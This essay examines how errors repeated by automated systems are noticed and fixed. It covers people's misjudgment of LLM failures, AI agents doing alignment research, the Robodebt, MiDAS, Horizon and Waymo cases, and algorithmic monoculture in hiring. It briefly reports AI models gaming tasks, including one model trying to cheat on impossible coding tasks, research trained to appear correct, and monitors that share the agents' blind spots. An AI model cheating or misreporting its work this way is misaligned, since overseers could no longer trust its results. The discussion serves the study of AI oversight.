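LLM users rarely have a rule as simple as "small circles". They usually predict how a model will do on a new question by imagining a person who gave the answers they have already seen. This can mislead them, because a person who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, but an LLM might not.

Vafa and colleagues collected examples of such guesses going wrong. People who saw Llama-2 70B solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then failed an arithmetic question. It also correctly tracked one player's position through a series of swaps in a football match but got another player's position wrong in an almost identical question.

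Vafa and colleagues' finding that more capable models could do worse in high-stakes use needs some qualification. They scored eight models on how well people's confidence matched the models' performance. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, if people would use a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right. It scored worst if people insisted on 99% confidence, but its 0.379 was only slightly below the best model's 0.392. The researchers also estimated people's confidence with a program trained on the survey answers, since nobody had judged most of the pairs of questions.

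Later work supports the general point that people expect LLMs to fail the way humans do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that questions that are hard for humans are also hard for an LLM. The paper also reports a related habit, self-projection, in which people expect an AI to make the choices they would make. People with these expectations will check an LLM's work on hard questions and overlook its mistakes on easy ones.

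A surprising failure might at least make users more cautious. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults. Each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. Some saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, others on the most complex. All participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

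People bid less the more often they had seen the tool fail, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Failures on easy diagrams are stranger than failures on hard ones, but they lowered bids only slightly more (23 cents against 25), and the difference could be due to chance.

Participants also reacted weakly to the number of failures. With a 50-cent reward, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. Bids fell by only 6 cents, while the tool's value fell by 20. Some of this caution may have come from participants' doubts about their own ability, because they had to write the tool's instructions. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary how easily people can learn the pattern of errors, which this one didn't do.

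### Mistakes in AI-written research

The experiments so far involve outputs that an expert could check. AI companies are also beginning to use AI agents for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and there may be no one who knows the right answers in that work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents' mistakes in this research will be harder to spot than people's mistakes in similar work.

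They set aside deliberate sabotage of the research by agents and focus on honest mistakes in tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a laboratory experiment shows about how a model will behave once people are using it. They worry that developers could combine many persuasive but faulty results into a safety assessment and release a dangerous system because of it.

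The first of their five reasons is training for human approval. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. This discourages mistakes that raters notice but not those they overlook, so the remaining mistakes are disproportionately the kind that reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and training removes errors in the same proportions:

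| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total | Share that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 76% |
| After training | 8 | 16 | 24 | 43% |

The remaining errors are harder to find on average, but reviewers miss about 14 instead of 24, so the research has improved. Reviewers are worse off only if training also produces convincing new mistakes, or if finding so few errors makes them complacent. Bowkis and colleagues think convincing new mistakes are a real danger, because this kind of training rewards research for appearing correct.

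People can also miss a machine's mistakes because the mistakes are unfamiliar. Reviewers look for the errors they know people tend to make. An agent building a test of whether a model is scheming might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it, even though it is easy to correct.

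Results are harder to combine when they come from agents with the same training. If copies of one model write ten papers that all find a new system safe, the papers may depend on the same mistaken assumption, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, even if each is reasonable on its own. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents with the same training to share more of them.

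Agents can produce research much faster than people can read it, which means more errors in total and more pressure to review each paper quickly. A larger body of evidence also has more hidden connections between its parts.

The last reason is that reviewers can't find the mistake in an argument they don't understand. An advanced agent might rely on concepts that no human shares, or on patterns it has learned from more data than anyone could read.

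Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research is also full of errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Later experiments and theories corrected them. Alignment researchers may not have the chance to correct a mistake if the first sign of it is the release of a dangerous system.

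All of this is an argument, since the paper doesn't compare how often reviewers notice mistakes in AI-written and human-written research. It gives examples of current models' misbehaviour, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but says many such errors are relatively easy to catch. The evidence on automation bias makes the argument about volume and hurried review plausible. The argument about reasoning that nobody can follow is a prediction about systems more advanced than today's.

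### Letting a benchmark decide

One reply is to give agents problems on which success doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this for ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and made-up claims. They cite Bowkis's argument and answer that they judge whether a fix works by an objective benchmark rather than by a fallible human's opinion.

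For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small model. A separate program scored each attempt on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that made the model significantly less capable. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also used a benchmark that the agents didn't know about and an open-ended audit that put the model in difficult situations, to check that a method had fixed the fault and not just raised the scores.

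The agents' top-ranked method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

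The results show that a reviewer's blind spots matter less when a good test exists, but the choice of test matters a lot. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A whole series of bad fixes could pass a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, as spending did for the health algorithm. Some of the benchmarks used an LLM to grade answers. The monitor that checked the agents' code for cheating also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their blind spots.

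The reply therefore narrows Bowkis's argument without refuting it. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, while Bowkis's main concern is with questions that have no such test. No benchmark can settle whether good scores on a set of benchmarks mean that a model is safe to release, so someone must still make that judgment.

### A blind test with planted flaws

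An experiment could measure whether reviewers miss more mistakes in AI-written research than in human-written research. The organisers would collect reports by people and by AI agents, put known flaws in some, and disguise who wrote each one. Experienced researchers would then review them without knowing which reports were flawed, or how many. The organisers would have to include sound reports to identify reviewers who catch every flaw only because they object to everything.

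If reviewers caught 60% of the flaws in human reports and 40% of those in AI reports, the test would need about 95 flawed reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula for résumé audits. It would need more reports if the same few people reviewed them all. The result would also show how much to trust a review that finds no flaws.

Choosing the flaws would be difficult. If people invented them, the flaws would probably resemble human mistakes, and the test would miss the unfamiliar ones that Bowkis is worried about. Real errors that agents had made and somebody had later discovered would be better, though these would exclude any that nobody has found yet. The organisers would also have to match the human and AI errors for subtlety.

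Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise as future work, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. In the nearest experiment, several teams searched for a flaw that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those teams could investigate the model with specialised tools, so the experiment did not test people who had only a finished report.

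## How quickly have repeated machine errors been found and fixed in practice?

Outsiders have often noticed repeated machine errors within weeks or months, but some organisations running the machines have taken years to accept that anything was wrong, and compensating the victims has taken even longer.

The time taken to find and fix repeated machine errors varied widely in four well-documented cases. Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Horizon is the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, which relies on self-employed sub-postmasters to run most of its branches. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had to recall its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses.

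| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Horizon | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What repeated | A false assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight | Automatic findings of fraud | Several bugs that created false shortfalls | Driving on while a school bus was still stopped |
| Reach | About 433,000 people | About 20,000 people falsely accused | About 1,000 people wrongly convicted | 3,067 vehicles |
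| Who noticed | Government lawyers, then recipients and journalists | Claimants, journalists and the state auditor | Sub-postmasters | Waymo, journalists and a school district |
| Time from launch until the operator changed course | Over 4 years | 22 months | About 20 years | About 2 months |
| Repair | Refunds, cancelled debts and two settlements | A two-year review and refunds | Over £1.2 billion in compensation so far | A software update, which regulators are now investigating |

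These cases aren't a fair sample. Governments hold inquiries into disasters, not into a wrong formula that an office corrects the same week, so the delays are probably longer than usual. On the other hand, the table can't include errors that nobody has found yet.

### Averaged incomes in Australia and Michigan

Robodebt compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while on benefits. Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. If the two figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered, often a whole year.

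Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully declared no income for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reported A$26,000 for the year. The program would have averaged this to A$1,000 a fortnight, counted A$13,000 as undeclared income while she was on benefits, and demanded some of the benefits back.

Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law, according to the royal commission's overview of the scandal, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the difficulty by not mentioning averaging. After pilots in 2015, the Department of Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016 and began sending 20,000 notices a week. By December the media were running many stories about people whose debts were demonstrably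 wrong. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed.

Repetition on this scale therefore exposed the error within about three months of the full launch, but the government defended the scheme for almost three more years.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme and might have stopped it sooner, but reported in April 2017 that its rules accurately reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

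The other check was the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, which first ruled the scheme unlawful on 8 March 2017. The royal commission counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected the use of averaging, according to a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Each ruling identified an error in the debts of a huge number of people, but the department corrected only the debts of those who had appealed and went on averaging everyone else's income. It never appealed against these rulings to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made them public, as The Canberra Times explains.

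The government stopped relying on averaged income to claim debts only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court. Its most senior legal adviser concluded in September 2019 that averaged income could not prove a debt without other evidence, and a minister announced the change that November.

Michigan made a similar mistake. According to Government Technology, its fraud-detection system, MiDAS, ran without human review from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and some of the people it falsely accused faced criminal charges. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that when the state first reviewed some of them, 93% of the findings it checked were wrong.

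The state also reviewed about 28,000 findings in which employees had some role. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) had checked 14,454 of these and overturned 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and wrongly treated the average as evidence that the person had worked in weeks when they reported no wages.

Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Human involvement didn't stop the averaging, which was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. A reviewer who follows the same wrong rule as the program will usually agree with the program's result.

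### Missing money at the Post Office

The Post Office's Horizon software had many different faults. From 1999 it sometimes showed that a branch was short of money when it wasn't, and the Post Office made sub-postmasters pay the difference or prosecuted them. The public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives as a result, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

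Some of the faults were intermittent, including one named after the Callendar Square branch in Scotland, which the High Court examined in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters. When part of the software failed to release its hold on a branch's data, the branch's terminals stopped sharing transactions properly, and staff could record the same transfer twice. A Fujitsu engineer wrote in 2006 that the problem had been around for years and affected several branches most weeks. A sub-postmaster who tried to demonstrate it to an investigator would probably have seen the system work normally.

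Another fault was easier to reproduce. In 2015 a sub-postmaster who served the village of Dalmellington was recording a delivery of cash when the screen seemed to freeze. Each time she pressed Enter, Horizon recorded the delivery again, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Once Fujitsu understood the cause, it searched its records and found 112 instances at 88 branches. This fits Mullainathan's argument, since diagnosing one error led investigators to the others, but the fault had been occurring for five years by then.

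The Post Office settled the case in December 2019, days before the court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. The inquiry later concluded that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*.

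### Driverless cars and school buses

Waymo found and corrected its error far faster. Its cars already had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on, even though the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

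Waymo put the new version on most of its cars in mid-September. Its own monitoring picked up the first known incident on 22 September, and engineers traced the cause in October, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known incident, and nobody had to bring a car to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

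Outsiders were slower to notice the extent of the problem. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report about a bus in Atlanta, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The Atlanta incident also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own bus cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that none of the district's bus drivers had mentioned a problem, but the footage showed Waymo cars passing buses illegally since the first week of classes in August, so some of those violations may predate the faulty version's arrival on most cars.

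Violations continued after the update. Austin had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.

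That incident had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired, although the two would have looked the same to a bystander. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had been adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

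An Austin school police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers seldom reoffend after getting a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The criticism is fair, since the cars kept repeating the violation while the district issued tickets. But five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus on 12 January. Tickets might have kept those drivers from reoffending, but would not have stopped other drivers from committing the same violation.

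### Why repetition didn't bring quick discovery

A repeated error produces a pattern, but victims usually saw only their own cases. Many sub-postmasters recall the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Robodebt's debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, so recipients couldn't easily tell that averaging was the cause or that it had happened to others. In Michigan, a state audit found that the agency needed to do more to tell people why it had accused them (FOX 17, 2016).

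The operators had the full set of cases and could have looked for the pattern. In Michigan, only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 92% of all the findings were wrong. But an agency that loses more than nine appeals in ten has good reason to check the rest. Poor notices also kept some people from appealing in time, so the agency got fewer warnings than it should have.

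Trust in the computer explains only part of the delay. Robodebt's planners expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching, and the royal commission found that officials had been dishonest to conceal the scheme's weak legal basis. The department's lawyers already knew most of what an auditor could have learned from unlimited testing of the program.

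The operators also made individuals prove that the computer was wrong. Before Robodebt, government staff examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted recipients and employers before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The letters omitted the compliance team's telephone number so that people would respond online. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact at all, and the program could use averaging when someone didn't respond.

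English law made this worse for sub-postmasters. Until 1999, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs, which the defendants didn't have. The presumption was especially hard to overcome when a fault was intermittent, because a system that worked in a demonstration could still have failed on the day the money seemed to disappear.

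Waymo's situation was different in almost every respect. Anyone who saw the footage could tell that a car had passed a stopped bus. The school district had its own cameras, so it didn't depend on the company's records. Waymo owned the cars and received data from them, and a regulator could order a recall. Even so, the company disputed the district's assessment of the risk and refused to suspend service when children were boarding.

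### Stopping an error and undoing it

Operators can usually stop an error quickly once they accept that their program is wrong. Waymo needed 12 days to update its cars, and the Australian government used an announcement to end debts based only on income averaging.

Undoing the damage takes much longer. The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It paid about A$112 million more in 2022 under a first settlement. In June 2026, six and a half years after the averaging stopped, a court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share that money, and the total cost to the government is above A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

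Michigan's unemployment agency took two years to finish reviewing its fraud cases and was then refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The unemployment agency later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reports. In Britain, the Post Office announced after the inquiry's first report that 9,100 victims of Horizon had received a total of over £1.2 billion.

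Errors are easier to correct when they share a cause. The Australian government could cancel every debt that depended on averaging without establishing what each person had really earned. Michigan's reviewers similarly reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many employers were reluctant to do. The courts at first had to review the Horizon convictions one by one, because the software had many faults and each conviction had its own evidence. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of them together instead of waiting for the courts.

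### Repairing the health algorithm

The health algorithm that Mullainathan and his colleagues studied was much easier to repair, because it only needed a target other than spending alone.

After finding the problem at one hospital, Obermeyer, Mullainathan and their colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed it in a national set of about 3.7 million patients. The company found that Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the company then built a version that predicted a combination of health and spending, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

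The result strongly supports the claim that a simple algorithm with a known fault is easy to correct. The team changed one design choice, kept the rest of the algorithm, and measured the effect on millions of past cases before any patient depended on the new version. But the 84% figure describes only the algorithm's scores. It doesn't show how many hospitals adopted the new version, whether their doctors enrolled more of the right patients, or whether those patients became healthier.

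### Changing people's decisions

Mullainathan doubted that training could do much to make hiring managers less biased, and experiments support his doubt. In a 2016 study of 6,321 participants, Lai and colleagues tested nine short exercises for reducing implicit racial bias, meaning automatic associations that people may not endorse. All nine reduced it immediately, but none still had an effect hours or days later. In 2019 Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of similar methods and found no evidence that changing these associations changed how people behaved.

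Training at work hasn't done much better. In *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training*, Chang and colleagues (2019) tested an hour-long course in an experiment with 3,016 employees of a large international company. The course improved some attitudes but did little to change most employees' behavior.

People can sometimes correct themselves when they learn about a specific bias. Economists found that referees in American professional basketball called more fouls on players of a different race, and the finding received wide publicity in 2007. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018) report that the bias had persisted until then and disappeared in the following seasons, although the league said it had not changed the referees' training or incentives. However, referees may be unusually easy to correct because the league reviews their calls and millions of people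 watch them.

Rules that limit discretion have a more dependable effect. Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the gap in average sentence length between two typical US federal judges fell from 17% to 11% after sentencing guidelines took effect. Differences between judges grew again after the guidelines became advisory. Guidelines make people behave a little more like software. A legislature can correct a bad guideline for every judge at once, but until it does, every judge who follows it will repeat the mistake, as Michigan's staff did with averaged wages.

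### Fixing an LLM

An LLM's developer can update every copy of a model as easily as Waymo updated its cars, but may not know exactly what the update changed. The health algorithm's error came from a design choice that could be identified and corrected. An LLM's behaviour instead depends on billions of numbers that the developer adjusts by training the model on examples, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "don't deceive the user".

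Suppose a lawyer reports that a model has invented a court case. The developer trains the model on thousands of legal questions until it stops inventing cases, and every user gets the new version the next day. The training might have reduced fabrication in general, or only fabrication of court cases. If the developer tests the model only on legal questions, it could conclude that the problem is fixed while the model still invents medical studies.

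Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found this kind of limited repair in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They used older Claude models, which sometimes misbehaved in a test of fictional dilemmas. When they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. Training a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas resembled the test less but worked better, cutting the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

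A repair can therefore also fix other forms of an error if the training conveys the general principle, but developers can't yet count on that. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Testing a repaired model on cases that differ from the training examples in subject, wording and length reduces the risk of mistaking a narrow fix for a general one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did something similar when they scored their agents' fixes on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Such tests still can't rule out forms of the error that nobody has thought to test.

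Updates can also introduce errors. An update caused Waymo's cars to start driving past school buses, and because the company can update its whole fleet at once, the error spread as efficiently as the later fix.

### More known flaws than repairs

AI can now find some kinds of error much faster than people can fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found in software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

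The true share may be higher, since maintainers could have repaired some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. They may also have had little time to deal with recent reports. These flaws are in ordinary software rather than in an AI's judgments, but the same imbalance could arise with AI errors, because an auditor can automate much of the search while repairs still need people's attention. Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a correction, check that it doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. If a team receives 20 valid reports a week and can fix five, it will have 780 unrepaired flaws after a year, even if each one was easy to find.

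## How much damage can a shared error do before it is caught?

A shared error can do far more damage at once than scattered errors, even if it does no more on average. The total damage depends on how soon somebody notices the error and how long the operator then takes to stop it.

### The same average with bigger swings

Consider again a benefits office that decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 5% of them wrong. If the clerks err independently, the office should expect 500 wrong decisions, with a standard deviation of

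√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 22

In about 95% of years, the number of errors will fall between 457 and 543.

Now let one program decide every claim, with a 5% chance each year that a single fault makes all of its decisions wrong and a 95% chance that it makes no mistakes. The average is still 500 errors a year, but the standard deviation is

10,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2,179

That is 100 times as large. In 19 years out of 20 nobody suffers, and in the other year everybody does.

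Most real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. If every pair of decisions has an error correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 × [1 + 9,999ρ])

| Correlation between errors | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 219 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 690 |
| 1 | 500 | 2,179 |

A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but over 10,000 decisions it makes the swings ten times as large.

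Bigger swings in the number of mistakes do no extra harm if the office can correct any number at the same cost per mistake, but they do when its capacity is limited. An office with staff for 1,000 appeals a year would always keep up with independent errors, but the program's bad year would leave it with a backlog of 9,000. However, an office that suddenly decided every claim wrongly would probably find out within days. A fault that wrongly refuses only people with two employers could last much longer, because it harms hundreds of people without making the office's overall results look unusual.

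### When faster detection outweighs scale

A simple formula combines the size of an error with its duration:

expected harm = decisions per day × error rate × days until detection × harm per error

A clerk who decides 20 claims a day and misreads a rule that affects 5% of them makes one wrong decision a day, or 500 if a supervisor takes 500 days to notice. A program that misreads the same rule but decides 10,000 claims a day makes 500 wrong decisions on its first day. To keep the harm equal, the office would have to catch the program's mistake 500 times as quickly as the clerk's. Faster detection reduces the total harm only if it shortens the time to detection by a larger factor than automation raises the number of decisions per day.

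If the program replaced 500 clerks, however, the fair comparison is with all 500. If each clerk had misread a rule in a different way, together they would also have made 500 wrong decisions a day. The program would then do less harm if the office caught its fault sooner than it would have caught the average clerk's. The program's scale makes it more harmful if most of the clerks had read the rules correctly, or if automation lets the office make many more decisions than before, as happened with Robodebt.

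The formula also treats the time to detection as independent of scale, but more victims mean more chances for someone to notice. Suppose one wrongly refused claimant in 1,000 recognises the mistake and persuades an official to look into it. On average, the office will make 1,000 wrong decisions before that happens, whether the program makes them in two days or the clerk makes them in 1,000 days. But if the office then needs another 60 days to accept the complaint and change the rule, the clerk will make 60 more wrong decisions and the program will make 30,000.

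This fits the history of Robodebt, which the Australian government kept defending long after the press exposed the error. An operator that makes decisions on a large scale therefore needs a way to stop quickly, as well as a way to find mistakes.

Even a quick response can come too late. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The fault was in ordinary software, but an AI company that updates all its customers at once could cause a similar failure.

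### How a better algorithm can leave two firms worse off

A shared algorithm can also do harm without breaking down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can both hire worse employees by adopting the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than their own evaluators.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both firms. The human evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

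Suppose there are three candidates, worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 52.7% of the time, and the algorithm does so 55.2% of the time. (These figures use the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan studied. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor.) The average value of a hire is then:

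| Firms' choices | Firm using the algorithm | Firm using a human evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Both use human evaluators | – | $60,100 |
| One uses each | $61,800 | $59,500 |
| Both use the algorithm | $59,900 | – |

A firm does better with the algorithm whichever method its rival uses. It gets $61,800 rather than $60,100 if the rival uses a human evaluator, and $59,900 rather than $59,500 if the rival uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm, and each gets $59,900 instead of the $60,100 it would have had if both had kept their human evaluators.

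One reason is that when both firms use the same ranking, the firm hiring second has to take the algorithm's second choice. An independent evaluator would have offered its own first choice. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. The other reason is that a more accurate algorithm helps the firm hiring first take the best candidate, which leaves a weaker pool for its rival. Each firm considers its own gain from switching and ignores the loss it causes the other.

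The loss is only about 0.3% in this example, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. An accurate enough algorithm makes everyone better off, and in one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms each hire in their own interest, they still get at least half the total value that the best possible set of choices would give them. This holds for any number of firms, but it assumes that no hire has a negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can be arbitrarily biased, the loss has no limit.

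An ordinary audit would not reveal this harm, because the algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator and a firm that tested each separately would keep using it. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the harm might be hard to notice because it can continue at a low level without a sudden failure. But their result concerns idealised firms and shows that such losses are possible, not that they are common.

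### Rejected by every employer

Applicants have a different reason to worry about a shared algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines an objection that Creel and Hellman made in 2022. An employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason, such as the typeface of their résumés, does each of them limited harm, because the next employer will have different quirks. An algorithm can pick up an equally arbitrary rule from an accident in its training data. If every employer uses that algorithm, they will all reject the same people. Creel and Hellman consider this wrong even if those people don't belong to a legally protected group.

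Something like this seems to have happened to Kyle Behm, whose story Hedden and Raghavan take from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. One employer after another turned him down. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

This can happen even when employers use different programs. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider a small group of qualified people who are missing from a shared set of training data. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Twenty companies could each train a different model on such a sample, and all 20 models might reject every member of the group, because nothing in the data shows that these people are qualified. The models could still be very accurate overall,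 because the group is so small.

Kim and colleagues simulated the problem with LLMs. They had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then imagined a group of firms that were all filling the same kind of job. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms had picked applicants at random, the share who got no interview would have been

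0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3%

When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms had used the same LLM, 75% would have got no interview, because every firm would have chosen the same people.

The simulation, which used models from 2024, shows that applying to 20 firms gives an applicant far fewer independent chances than it appears to, even when the firms use a variety of models. The 20% figure doesn't measure error, because twenty employers with perfect judgment would all choose the same quarter of applicants and leave the other 75% without an interview. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the résumés may have been unsuitable for the job.

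### Do applicants lose overall?

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, challenge the idea that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If 100 people apply for 60 jobs and employers fill them all, 40 people will go without work however the employers choose, though a shared algorithm changes which 40.

In Peng and Garg's model, all employers look for the same qualities but judge them imperfectly. When many employers each make their own assessment, a strong applicant who gets a low score from one by bad luck will almost certainly get a high score from another. The strongest applicants therefore get nearly all the jobs, as long as extreme errors are rare. When employers share one assessment, a strong applicant who gets a low score by bad luck has that score with every employer, and a weaker applicant gets the job.

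Yet applicants are better off on average with the shared assessment, because those who get one offer get many and can choose between them. In the model, everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. When employers judge separately, more applicants end up with a job lower on their list. Not everyone benefits from the shared assessment, since some applicants are more likely to get their first choice but also more likely to get nothing.

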